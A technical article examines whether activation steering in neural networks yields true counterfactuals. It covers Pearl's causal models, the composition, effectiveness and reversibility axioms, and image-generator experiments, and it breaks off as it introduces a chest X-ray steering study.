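# Do steered outputs count as counterfactuals? Testing activation steering for composition, reversibility and effectiveness

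## What a counterfactual is and what activation steering does

Activation steering changes what a neural network produces by editing the numbers it computes partway through, without retraining it. Researchers use it to make language models more truthful, to change the topic of a text, and to add or remove things in generated images. They often read the result as a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had one thing been different. For example, in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) took the internal description that an image network computes from a patient's chest X-ray and switched on a component that is most active on X-rays showing pacemakers. They then had a second network draw an X-ray to match the edited description. If the new picture is a counterfactual, it shows what this patient's X-ray would have looked like with a pacemaker.

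The picture may not show this patient. It might show a pacemaker but also a different rib cage or a larger heart, which would make it a good X-ray of somebody else with a pacemaker. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a precise account of what it takes for the picture to show this patient, and most of that account goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

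### Structural causal models and the three steps

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a package of four things: background variables $U$, which factors outside the model determine; variables $V$, which the model itself determines; one function for each variable in $V$; and a probability distribution over $U$. Each function has the form

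$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, u_i)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$ stands for the parents of the variable, meaning its direct causes, and $u_i$ for its exogenous noise. The arrow matters. It marks an assignment, with causes on the right and the effect on the left, so that changing a cause changes the effect and not the other way round.

Exogenous noise is everything that shapes the outcome but is not a modelled cause, so "noise" does not mean error here. For a chest X-ray whose only modelled parent is the presence of a pacemaker, the noise includes the patient's bones, posture and lungs, and the machine's settings. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, write the image as $x := g(\epsilon, \mathrm{pa})$ and its counterfactual as $x^* := g(\epsilon, \mathrm{pa}^*)$. The parents change, but $\epsilon$, which contains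 almost everything that makes the image one of this particular patient, stays the same.

Nobody observes the noise directly, so one has to work it out from what did happen. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, go through a case small enough to check by hand. $X$ is the time a student spends in an after-school programme, $H$ the amount of homework the student does, and $Y$ the exam score, all in standard deviations above the average:

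$$X = U_X, \qquad H = 0.5X + U_H, \qquad Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y$$

A student, Joe, has $X = 0.5$, $H = 1$ and $Y = 1.5$. What would Joe have scored with twice the homework?

Abduction comes first: infer the noise behind the observed outcome. The equations leave only one possibility, $U_X = 0.5$, $U_H = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ and $U_Y = 1.5 - 0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.4 \times 1 = 0.75$. Next comes action, which means deleting the equation for $H$ and putting $H = 2$ in its place. The last step, prediction, runs the altered equations with Joe's own noise:

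$$Y = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.75 = 1.9$$

So Joe would have scored 1.9 instead of 1.5. Without abduction, we would instead calculate the average score if a school forced $H = 2$ on every student. That average is $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, because everything else averages out to zero. It is correct for students in general but far too low for Joe.

The action step changes only the chosen variable and its effects. Students who choose to do that much homework have usually spent more time in the programme too, but Joe's $X$ stays at 0.5 because homework is not a cause of $X$ in this model. Similarly, heart disease leads to pacemakers, so people with pacemakers tend to have abnormal hearts. The counterfactual X-ray should still show this patient's heart at its original size (leaving aside what years of pacing might do to it), whereas a generator that enlarges the heart when it adds the pacemaker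 shows a typical pacemaker patient instead.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what we can expect to see given what we have already seen. Intervention concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside, which Pearl writes as $do(X = x)$. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one observed case if a variable had been set differently.

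Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented population of patients and a drug to show how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and only resistant patients have high blood pressure.

| Question | Level | Probability of survival |
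|---|---|---|
| How many of those who took the drug survived? | Association | 0.74 |
| How many would survive if everybody had to take it? | Intervention | 0.25 |
| Of those who went without it and died, how many would it have saved? | Counterfactual | 0.02 |

The first row makes the drug look good, since only 0.32 of the patients who went without it survived. But 0.40 of the population would survive if nobody took the drug, and only 0.25 if everybody did. The counterfactual row is different again because a patient's death without the drug makes it less likely that the patient was resistant, and so less likely that the drug would have helped. An experiment cannot use that evidence in the same way, since doctors cannot go back and treat a patient who has died.

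More data does not close this gap. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, complete knowledge at one level does not determine every answer at the level above. Two models can predict the same result for every possible experiment but imply different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same distinction in neural networks with a language model's refusals of harmful requests. If a pattern in one of the model's layers predicts refusal, one may conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If editing the pattern changes how often the model refuses, then the edit affects refusal under the conditions tested. The counterfactual question is what change to the model's internal state would have made it refuse a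 particular prompt that it complied with. An answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

A language model usually picks each next word at random, with some words more probable than others. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that running an edited model again draws a new sample from a changed distribution. This result is interventional, but it is easy to mistake for a counterfactual because steering appears to change only one thing. To find out what a given sentence would have been under the edit, one must keep the randomness of the original draw, which is part of the exogenous noise.

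### Activations and how researchers edit them

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one vector (an ordered list of numbers) into another, $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$. The vector a layer produces for a given input is that layer's activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every word or word fragment has its own activation at every layer, typically with thousands of entries. Steering changes one or more of these vectors and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

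The simplest edit adds something. In the notation of *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), with the activation written here as $a$,

$$\tilde a = a + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. The work lies in finding $v$. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) gives about the cheapest recipe there is: run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", record the activations at the same layer, and subtract one from the other. With that vector added, a model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love where it had previously produced an insult. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL (a language model with 1.5 billion parameters), raised the success rate at steering the text to weddings from a baseline of about 2% to over 90%.

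A single pair of prompts differs in all sorts of ways besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition therefore averages over two whole sets of examples, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes. If $D_c$ holds, say, harmful requests and $D_{c'}$ harmless ones, then

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{c'}|}\sum_{x \in D_{c'}} a(x)$$

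Differences that run through the whole set remain after averaging, while those that vary from example to example cancel out. If the harmful requests also happen to be longer or ruder, $v$ will partly represent length or rudeness too.

Both recipes require somebody to know in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the other way round. It is a small additional network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features, and people attach labels to the features afterwards. In its basic form it encodes an activation as a long vector $z$ and then rebuilds the activation from $z$:

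$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come from training, which rewards an accurate $\hat a$ and penalises large entries in $z$, so most entries end up at zero. Each entry $z_i$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $w_i$ below, is the direction in activation space that the feature contributes. Abdulaal and colleagues used an SAE that turns 768 numbers into 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active for a typical X-ray. Their encoder is a variant that computes separately whether a feature is on and how strongly. The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, and the difference $a - \hat a$ is the reconstruction error.

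Clamping sets one feature to a chosen value $\beta$, leaves the other features alone, and decodes:

$$\tilde z_i = \beta, \quad \tilde z_j = z_j \text{ for } j \neq i, \qquad \tilde a = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, \tilde z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + (a - \hat a)$$

The last term puts the reconstruction error back, so that the SAE's own inaccuracy does not count as part of the edit. Not every implementation includes it. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) does, in a method that steers SAE features to produce what it terms "quasi-counterfactual" texts. With the error restored, the formula collapses to

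$$\tilde a = a + (\beta - z_i)\, w_i$$

which is an addition again, except that the amount now depends on where the feature already stood.

That dependence is the difference between clamping and plain addition. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell contrast setting every patient's insulin to the same level with adding 5 mg/l to whatever level each patient has. Only the first is an ordinary $do(X = x)$, because adding the same amount leaves patients at different levels. A steering vector works like the added dose. Adding "honesty" with a coefficient of 3 doesn't set honesty to a particular value, so a researcher must state the intended value before anyone can check whether the output has it.

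Instead of adding a direction, one can remove it. For a direction $u$ of length one, projecting it out gives

$$\tilde a = a - (u^\top a)\, u$$

The product $u^\top a$ measures how far the activation extends along $u$, and the subtraction sets this to zero. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the same operation for whole subspaces, which researchers use to remove information about a concept such as gender or grammatical number. Newer methods also scale or rotate activations, or steer only when some condition holds.

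A toy case with two-number activations shows what each edit does to a pair of inputs that differ along the edited direction, here the first coordinate:

| Edit to the first coordinate | (3, 4) becomes | (1, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | (5, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Clamp to 6 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Project out | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

Addition preserves the difference between the inputs, while clamping and projection erase it. The toy case makes all of them look more selective than they are, because its two coordinates are at right angles. An SAE with 49,152 features in a space of 768 dimensions can't have all its directions at right angles. Some overlap, so pushing the activation along one direction also moves it some way along others.

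In Pearl's terms, the edit is the action and the rest of the network's computation is the prediction. Abduction has no obvious place, but two things stand in for it: the part of the activation that the edit leaves alone, which carries over whatever else the network computed about this input, and the original random draws, if the researcher has kept them. Monteiro and colleagues take a similar view of image generators, arguing that true abduction is impossible in general for deep networks because many different models can account for the same data. They therefore treat the generator as a black-box function that takes an observation, its parents and the altered parents and returns an altered observation. They test its outputs against three criteria that any counterfactual must meet: composition, reversibility and effectiveness.

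### What a steered output might be a counterfactual about

"Had there been a pacemaker" could place the pacemaker in the patient's chest, in the numbers inside the network, or in what those numbers represent. People often confuse these three readings, but testing each one requires very different evidence.

If the claim is about the patient, the relevant causal model describes bodies, surgeons and X-ray machines, and the image network is at best an approximation to that model, learned from pictures. Monteiro and colleagues warn that a network trained on biased data can entangle the effects of different causal parents, so adding a pacemaker to the image might also enlarge the heart. The answer also can't be checked against a real image, because nobody can X-ray the same patient at the same moment with and without the pacemaker.

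A claim about the network's internal numbers is at the other extreme. A trained network is a structural causal model, and unusually, anyone with the weights has every equation. Clamping a feature replaces one of those equations, and running the remaining layers solves the rest. If the random draws are the same, "had this activation been $\tilde a$, the output would have been this" is true, even when $\tilde a$ is a vector of random garbage. Every edit yields a true counterfactual about the numbers, so these counterfactuals don't establish anything about pacemakers, honesty or harm.

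The claims people care about are mostly about concepts inside the network, such as "Had the model represented this request as harmful, it would have refused." The researcher knows exactly which activations changed, but not whether that change amounts to the model representing the request as harmful, or whether it also amounts to something else. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" to mean only a subspace, so that what the subspace represents stays a separate empirical question. They also note that the usual evidence for a feature's label is associational, meaning that the label predicts when the feature will be active. This doesn't establish what the feature does when someone switches it on.

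The expected output alone does not show that steering has produced a counterfactual. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, distinguish edits that change the state a model goes on to compute with from edits that only push it towards the desired answer. The two can look identical on a single question. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) raises a related problem with multiple-choice tests, where an edit may improve the score by steering towards an answer's meaning or only towards its place in the list. The remedy is to apply the same edit to the same items with the answers encoded differently, and check whether it still steers towards the same meaning or the same place.

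Most claims made with steering are of this conceptual sort, judging by the names of the vectors, though nobody seems to have counted. Researchers have applied steering to truthfulness, refusal, moral profiles, values and cultural adaptation, none of which is a fact about one entry in a vector. They only occasionally try to predict what a particular person or object would have been like. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* explicitly takes the method's success as evidence that networks represent features of their input as directions, including something like a love–hate variable that keeps roughly the same direction across many inputs.

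Abdulaal and colleagues generated the X-rays to test whether their features correspond to distinct concepts, not to show patients what an implant would look like. For that purpose, an X-ray could still be good evidence if the pacemaker were an inch from where a surgeon would have put it. But it would be a problem if adding the pacemaker also enlarged the heart, because that would suggest that the feature labelled "pacemaker" represents something broader.

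## The three criteria and how they are measured on images

Even without a true counterfactual image for comparison, we can reject a generated image if it breaks rules that hold for counterfactuals from any causal model. Galles and Pearl (1997) gave three such rules in *Axioms of causal relevance*, and Monteiro and colleagues later translated them into measurements on image generators.

### The axioms

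Write $Y_x(u)$ for the value that $Y$ would take if somebody set $X$ to $x$, with $u$ standing for all the exogenous noise. For Joe, the student with the exam score of 1.5, $Y_{H=2}(u) = 1.9$. The composition axiom is

$$X_z(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y_{zx}(u) = Y_z(u)$$

In words, forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Joe's homework was $H = 1$, so forcing it to 1 leaves his score at 1.5. The subscript $z$ extends the rule to situations that are already hypothetical. Had Joe's time in the programme been 1 instead of 0.5, his homework would have risen to 1.25 and his score to 1.95. Forcing his homework to 1.25 as well must leave his score at 1.95.

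Effectiveness is shorter:

$$X_{xw}(u) = x$$

Effectiveness means that if we set $X$ to $x$, then $X$ is $x$, whatever else we set at the same time. This holds by definition in a system of equations, where setting $X$ means replacing its equation with $X = x$. We need to test it when we aren't sure that our intervention sets $X$.

Reversibility is the odd one:

$$Y_{xw}(u) = y \;\text{ and }\; W_{xy}(u) = w \;\Rightarrow\; Y_x(u) = y$$

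Reversibility says that if forcing $W$ to $w$ makes $Y$ equal $y$, and forcing $Y$ to $y$ makes $W$ equal $w$, then the two variables must already have had those values before either was forced. Galles and Pearl illustrate how this can fail with two players who copy each other's moves. If either player is forced to cooperate, the other cooperates too, but without intervention they may both be defecting, because mutual defection is just as stable. They attribute this failure to a description of the system that leaves out the players' previous moves. Reversibility holds again once the description includes them.

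The copying players form a feedback loop. Without such loops, reversibility follows from composition, because at most one of $W$ and $Y$ can affect the other. If $W$ doesn't affect $Y$, then $Y_x = Y_{xw}$, and $Y_{xw} = y$ is given, so $Y_x = y$. If $Y$ doesn't affect $W$, then $W_x = W_{xy} = w$. By composition, forcing $W$ to $w$ then makes no difference to $Y$, so $Y_x = Y_{xw} = y$.

(The two variables do have to be different ones. As Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, noticed, neither Galles and Pearl nor his own earlier work had said so. If $W$ and $Y$ are the same variable, effectiveness makes both premises true automatically, and the axiom would imply that whatever value we force on a variable is the value it already had.)

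### What the theorems prove

Logicians want a set of axioms for a class of models to be sound and complete. The axioms are sound if everything provable from them is true in every model of the class, and complete if everything true in every model of the class is provable from them.

Soundness is the easier half to prove. The proof assumes that the equations have exactly one solution, both as they stand and after any intervention. For composition, suppose $X$ equals $x$ in the solution to the original equations. That solution still satisfies the equations when $X = x$ replaces the equation for $X$. Since the altered equations have only one solution, the intervention leaves every other variable unchanged.

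In *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), Galles and Pearl showed that composition and effectiveness are sound and complete for models without feedback. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (1998), Halpern found that this result covers only models whose variables follow one fixed, known causal order, and that it needs extra axioms to specify the order. It also uses two further axioms that the proof's formal language cannot express, because it has "and" but no "or" or "not".

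Halpern proved more general versions in a richer language. For all models without feedback, the complete list of axioms is composition, effectiveness, equality (a variable can't have two values at once), definiteness (it has some value), and recursiveness (no chain of influence leads back to where it began), together with ordinary propositional logic. Reversibility follows from these. For models that may have feedback but always have a unique solution, reversibility replaces recursiveness. If the equations can have several solutions or none, the axioms must be reworded, and the language must be changed to express the difference between what holds in some solution and what holds in all of them.

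Monteiro and colleagues say these theorems show that the three properties are necessary and sufficient for counterfactuals in any causal model. The properties are necessary if solutions are unique, but calling them sufficient is misleading. Some axioms are missing from the list, and completeness guarantees only that a set of counterfactual statements consistent with the axioms is true in some causal model, which may not be the model of interest.

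A neural network has no feedback, because each layer depends only on earlier ones. A language model takes its own earlier words as input, but that isn't a loop in the relevant sense. Halpern points out that a system with feedback becomes one without it if every variable gets a separate copy for each moment in time. So for networks, reversibility in its original logical form follows from composition.

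Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, studies models in which the causes do not fully determine the effect. Even a weakened reversibility axiom fails in some of these models. One solution is to count the random draws as part of the exogenous noise, which makes the laws deterministic again.

Composition and effectiveness do not depend on Pearl's way of thinking about causes. They are also valid on the philosopher David Lewis's account, where "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. Reversibility is not valid on that account. Halpern gives an example with three variables that can each be 0 or 1. All three are 0 in the actual world, the next closest world is (1, 0, 0), and the one after that is (1, 1, 1). If we set the first two variables to 1, the third is 1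 in the closest world, and if we set the first and third to 1, the second is 1. Reversibility would then require the second and third to be 1 when we set only the first to 1, but in the closest world both are 0. Somebody who distrusts structural equations could therefore drop reversibility, but would find it hard to drop the other two axioms.

### Turning the axioms into measurements

The axioms are about variables in equations, and an image generator has no labelled equation for "pacemaker". Monteiro and colleagues get around this by folding abduction, action and prediction into one function, where $g$ is again the mechanism that produces an image from noise and parents:

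$$x^* = g(\mathrm{abduct}(x, \mathrm{pa}),\, \mathrm{pa}^*) = f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}^*)$$

This $f$ is the counterfactual function. The noise no longer appears in it explicitly, so one can test $f$ without ever seeing the noise. For Joe, with his time in the programme held fixed, it is

$$f(y, h, h^*) = y + 0.4\,(h^* - h)$$

and $f(1.5, 1, 2) = 1.9$, as before. Everything particular to Joe is in his actual score.

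Composition now becomes $f(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa}) = x$: a null intervention returns the original image. To measure how far a real generator $\hat f$ falls short, Monteiro and colleagues apply the null intervention $m$ times in a row and take the distance from where they began:

$$\text{composition}^{(m)} = d\big(x,\, \hat f^{(m)}(x, \mathrm{pa}, \mathrm{pa})\big)$$

The distance is the average difference in pixel intensity, and zero is a perfect score. Repeating the operation magnifies small flaws and shows, for example, whether the picture blurs or turns into a different one. Measures closer to human perception exist, but they depend on trained networks, which can have their own biases.

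Reversibility becomes the requirement that changing the parents and changing them back restores the image. This is not the axiom from the logic books, and it doesn't follow from composition. It needs the assumption that the mechanism is invertible, meaning that an image and its parents together determine the noise. Given that, the proof is short. The altered image is $x^* = g(\epsilon, \mathrm{pa}^*)$, so inverting it with the parents $\mathrm{pa}^*$ gives back the same $\epsilon$, and

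$$f(x^*, \mathrm{pa}^*, \mathrm{pa}) = g(\epsilon, \mathrm{pa}) = x$$

The metric is again a distance from $x$, after $m$ round trips.

Joe's case shows what happens without invertibility. Suppose the exam has a maximum score of 1.8, so that with twice the homework Joe would now score 1.8. Someone who sees only $H = 2$ and a score of 1.8 can't work out what he would have scored with $H = 1$, because anything from 1.4 to 1.8 is possible. Even a perfect counterfactual method could return 1.7 here and fail the round trip. Images often lose information in a similar way, as when dark glasses hide the colour of the eyes. Monteiro and colleagues concede that in most real settings it is hard to know whether the true mechanism is invertible. In their experiments they assume it is, for the sake of demonstration.

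Effectiveness requires the altered image to have the parents that were asked for. Checking this would take an oracle that reads the true parents off any image, and since there isn't one, they use a pseudo-oracle $\widehat{\mathrm{Pa}}_k$ for each parent $k$, either a program written for the purpose or a trained classifier:

$$\text{effectiveness}_k = d_k\big(\widehat{\mathrm{Pa}}_k(\hat f_k(x, \mathrm{pa}_k, \mathrm{pa}_k^*)),\, \mathrm{pa}_k^*\big)$$

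For categories such as digits, they report the percentage correct instead of a distance. The metric only makes sense if the outcome reveals the parent. A pacemaker is visible on an X-ray, but nobody could tell from Joe's score alone how much homework he did.

The subscript $k$ on $\hat f_k$ marks a partial intervention, which changes one parent and holds all the others fixed. "What if" can also mean letting the other parents respond. If Joe's time in the programme rises from 0.5 to 1, his score is 1.85 if his homework stays at 1, and 1.95 if his homework is free to respond. Both scores are correct, but for different questions. Under a partial intervention, any change in another parent counts as an error, even one that would follow naturally in the world. Partial interventions on different parents should also give the same image when applied in any order.

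### Digits, shapes and faces

Monteiro and colleagues first tried the metrics on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, which they coloured so that each image has two parents, digit and hue. The noise is the handwriting style, such as slant and thickness. Most of the generators were variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder draws an image from that code and the parents. To make a counterfactual, they encoded an image and decoded it with altered parents. They also trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real, and added a penalty for changing the image under a null intervention.

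For comparison, they included two methods that cannot perform abduction. One is the identity function, which returns its input image unchanged. The other is a VAE without its encoder, which draws the requested digit in the requested colour but in random handwriting. The figures below are for data in which digit and hue are independent. All columns except the second are errors, and for these, lower is better.

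| Method | Composition | Digit correct after changing it | Reversibility, digit | Hue error after changing it (% of range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity function | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 | 32.98 |
| VAE without encoder | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 | 1.32 |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 | 1.26 |
| GAN | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 | 1.55 |

The identity function returns the image unchanged, so it scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. Its effectiveness is at chance level: 10.5% is about what one expects when the requested digit matches the existing one a tenth of the time, and a hue error of 33 is the average gap between two random hues. The VAE without an encoder has excellent effectiveness but keeps nothing of the original image. Either method would look good if only its best scores were reported. Steering with a tiny coefficient is nearly the identity function, so good composition and reversibility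 scores mean little unless the edit is known to have an effect.

Each null intervention loses a little of the original image, so measuring after only one also makes the ordinary VAE look better than it is. The image's distance from the original grows from 5.98 after one pass to 17.36 after ten, close to the 19.04 for random handwriting.

The experiment then introduced confounding through a second version of the data, in which each digit has its own narrow band of colours. A third version is the same except that 1% of the images get a random hue. The test images always had independent digits and hues. A VAE trained on the second version still produced the requested digit 97.1% of the time, so a researcher who checked only the digit would have seen little wrong. But the hue, which should not have changed, was off by 10.74% of its range, compared with 1.29% for the same VAE trained on unconfounded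 data. As in the enlarged heart example, the generator had learned a correlation. Sevens came in a certain colour in the training data, so changing a digit to a seven changed the colour too.

To remedy this, they tested a simulated intervention that resamples the training data so that digit and hue become independent. This requires every combination of digit and hue to occur at least occasionally. Resampling reduced the hue error to 2.31% when the data included the 1% of odd-coloured images, but only to 6.38% without them.

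Pseudo-oracles can pick up the same bias. Monteiro and colleagues repeated the measurements with classifiers trained on the confounded data. On the version with 1% odd colours, the digit classifier's accuracy fell from 99.18% to 90.67% and the hue error rose from 1.38% to 6.34%. Resampling brought digit accuracy back up to 96.70% and hue error down to 4.11%. They conclude that the biased classifiers only slightly affect the ranking of the generators.

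That seems fair for the data with the odd colours but too generous for the data without them. There, the biased classifier put one VAE's digit accuracy at 53.8%, while the unbiased one put it at 97.1%. The biased classifier also gave all three VAEs higher digit scores when they were trained without resampling than with it (57.7% against 43.9% in the most extreme case), although the unbiased classifiers show that the VAEs trained without resampling change the colour along with the digit. The biased classifier had probably learned to recognise digits partly by colour, so a colour change that should have counted as an error made the digit easier to recognise. On the combined ranking, all six generators had average places between 3 and 4, which hardly separates them. Scoring steered text with a classifier carries the same risk if the classifier and the steering vector come from data with the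 same correlations.

The second dataset, 3D Shapes, consists of 480,000 computer-drawn scenes, one for every combination of six attributes such as floor colour and object shape. The VAE changed each attribute with 100% accuracy without changing the others, and its composition error was 1.62 after both one and ten null interventions. Good composition on this dataset is not evidence that a method preserves the individual, because the six attributes determine each picture completely. There is no noise to abduct, so a generator can ignore the original image and redraw it from the attributes.

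Faces have a great deal of it. For CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity photographs, Monteiro and colleagues used a much deeper VAE whose code has 42 layers, running from coarse to fine, and two attributes, smiling and eyeglasses. They could choose how many layers to take from the original photograph, with the rest drawn at random. The scores for smiling were:

| Code layers kept from the photograph | Composition error | Reversibility error | Effectiveness (F1) |
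|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.10 | 59.52 | 0.984 |
| 8 | 20.89 | 22.60 | 0.933 |
| 24 | 6.61 | 9.88 | 0.886 |
| 42 (all) | 3.66 | 5.70 | 0.848 |

F1 combines missed and false detections into one score, where 1 is best. The more of the person the generator keeps, the less reliably it changes the smile. The classifier that detects smiles scores only 0.934 on real photographs, yet the generator in the top row scores higher. Its smiles are presumably more obvious than real people's, which fits with it keeping almost nothing of the real person.

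Training can also shift the balance. A VAE is trained with a penalty that limits how much information the code carries about the image. In a related set of runs with all 42 layers kept, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 increased the composition error from 1.79 to 12.21 and the F1 from 0.536 to 0.952.

In *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference*, Wu, McConnell and Iriondo (2024) explain why this happens. A generator trained only to reproduce its input can ignore the attribute it is given, because the code can already contain everything needed to reproduce the image. When somebody changes the attribute, the generator may therefore redraw the original. The risk is greatest in deep VAEs, whose codes can have many more dimensions than the image. Conversely, if training only checks that the altered output looks typical for its new attribute, the generator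 can lose the features specific to the individual. Wu and colleagues therefore train on altered outputs as well, and add a term that penalises the model when the original and altered versions yield different codes.

This trade-off comes from imperfect generators, not from the axioms. The ideal counterfactual function satisfies all three at once, as Joe's does. The trade-off makes a score on one criterion hard to interpret without the others, because an editing method can always improve its composition score by editing less.

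### Medical images

None of these datasets is medical, though most of the team came from a group that works on medical imaging. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, developed a more powerful method with medical imaging in mind. Medical data are scarce and often under-represent some groups of patients, and realistic counterfactuals could help to fill the gaps. The researchers evaluate their images for composition and effectiveness but do not list reversibility among their tests. This omission is consistent with their models, which infer a range of possible noise values from an image instead of a single one, so changing an attribute and then changing it back may not restore the original image.

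Their way of handling fine detail bears on steering. The decoder gives each pixel an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and what remains of the real image is noise, $\epsilon = (x - \mu)/\sigma$. For the counterfactual, the altered parents give new values $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$, and the method puts the old noise back:

$$\tilde x = \tilde\mu + \tilde\sigma\,\epsilon$$

If the parents and the code stay the same, $\tilde\mu = \mu$ and $\tilde\sigma = \sigma$, so the formula returns $x$ exactly, however poor the decoder is. The SAE edits that add the reconstruction error back to the activation work the same way. Both methods satisfy composition by construction. This is sensible, but it means that a perfect composition score is no evidence that the code or the features capture the image well.

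Wu and colleagues applied counterfactual generation to gene expression in single cells, for example to predict how a cell that received one drug would have looked if it had received another. They report better results than earlier methods on this data and on faces and digits. Abdulaal and colleagues were the first to apply the criteria to steering, on chest X-rays edited through SAE features.

### What a pass shows

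A method that fails any one of the criteria is not producing counterfactuals, although for reversibility this is subject to the proviso about invertibility. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a method can pass all three and still be wrong about every patient.

A faulty generator can meet all three criteria. Suppose the true counterfactual adds a pacemaker and leaves the heart unchanged, but the generator enlarges the heart by a centimetre whenever it adds a pacemaker and shrinks it by a centimetre whenever it removes one. A null intervention neither adds nor removes a pacemaker, so the image stays the same and composition holds. Adding the pacemaker and then removing it restores the original heart, so reversibility holds. The pacemaker appears when requested, so effectiveness also holds unless heart size is among the attributes checked.

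In a worse case, a generator pairs up patients and swaps them, yet still scores perfectly on all three criteria. When asked to add a pacemaker to Anna's X-ray, it returns her partner Beth's X-ray with a pacemaker. When asked to remove the pacemaker from that image, it returns Anna's X-ray. If Anna and Beth are equally common types of patient, the generator also produces the right X-rays in the right proportions, both with and without pacemakers, so no amount of ordinary or experimental data would expose the swap. Adding more pseudo-oracles would ensure that Beth resembles Anna in every measured attribute, but she could still differ in others.

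Composition compares the original image with an unedited copy, reversibility compares it with the image produced by making an edit and then undoing it, and effectiveness is measured on the edited image alone. The three metrics don't detect these generators because none of them compares the original image with its counterfactual.

In causal inference, non-identifiability means that the data cannot settle which model is right. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues explain that a standard VAE need not recover the true model even from infinite data, because different codes can explain the same image equally well. They describe a variant in which the distribution of codes depends on the observed attributes, and cite a proof that this narrows the possibilities considerably. Monteiro and colleagues don't claim to solve the problem, and use the word "soundness" for what their metrics measure. In practice,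 a trained network is unlikely to learn anything as strange as swapping Anna with Beth. The growing heart is a much more realistic worry, because training on confounded data makes that kind of error more likely, as it did with the coloured digits.

### Why edits to activations pass automatically

Steering adds a further complication because a trained network is itself a structural causal model. Once the input and the random draws are fixed, its equations have exactly one solution, even after someone replaces some of them. The soundness theorems therefore apply, so composition, effectiveness and the original reversibility axiom hold for the network's activations under every possible edit.

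After a layer is overwritten, it contains whatever numbers were written to it, so effectiveness holds. Composition holds too, because if those are the numbers the layer already had, the later layers compute what they would have computed anyway. Either check could therefore fail only because of a bug in the code.

Some apparent failures are mislabelled edits. Suppose someone clamps an SAE feature to the value it already has and decodes without restoring the reconstruction error. This replaces the activation $a$ with the slightly different $\hat a$, so the output may well change. The change looks like a violation of composition, but the intervention was null only for the feature, not for the activation, and only if one takes the SAE's description of the activation to be complete. Similarly, if an answer is still dishonest after somebody adds an "honesty" vector, the mistake was to call the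 new activation "honest", since the network computed exactly what follows from that activation.

So the criteria can fail only for the concept that an edit is supposed to change, and that is where they are worth applying. Besides having access to the weights, the researcher has to decide what value the concept had before the edit, since otherwise no edit counts as null, and needs a way to measure the concept in the output that doesn't share the edit's errors.

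## A test of the criteria on steered chest X-rays

Abdulaal and colleagues built SAE-Rad to write radiology reports. It finds the SAE features that are active on an X-ray, looks up their labels, and has a language model join the labels into a report. A wrong label would give a doctor a wrong finding, so the researchers wanted evidence that the features correspond to their labels. In an experiment based on the work of Monteiro and colleagues, they edited two features and examined the resulting X-rays. This still seems to be the only experiment that applies the three criteria directly to steered features.

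### From X-ray to edited X-ray

The images come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Rad-DINO, an image network specialised in chest X-rays, summarises each image as a class token, a single vector of 768 numbers. This token is the activation that Abdulaal and colleagues edit. Their SAE reconstructs the tokens from its 49,152 features, capturing 84.3% of the variance in the originals.

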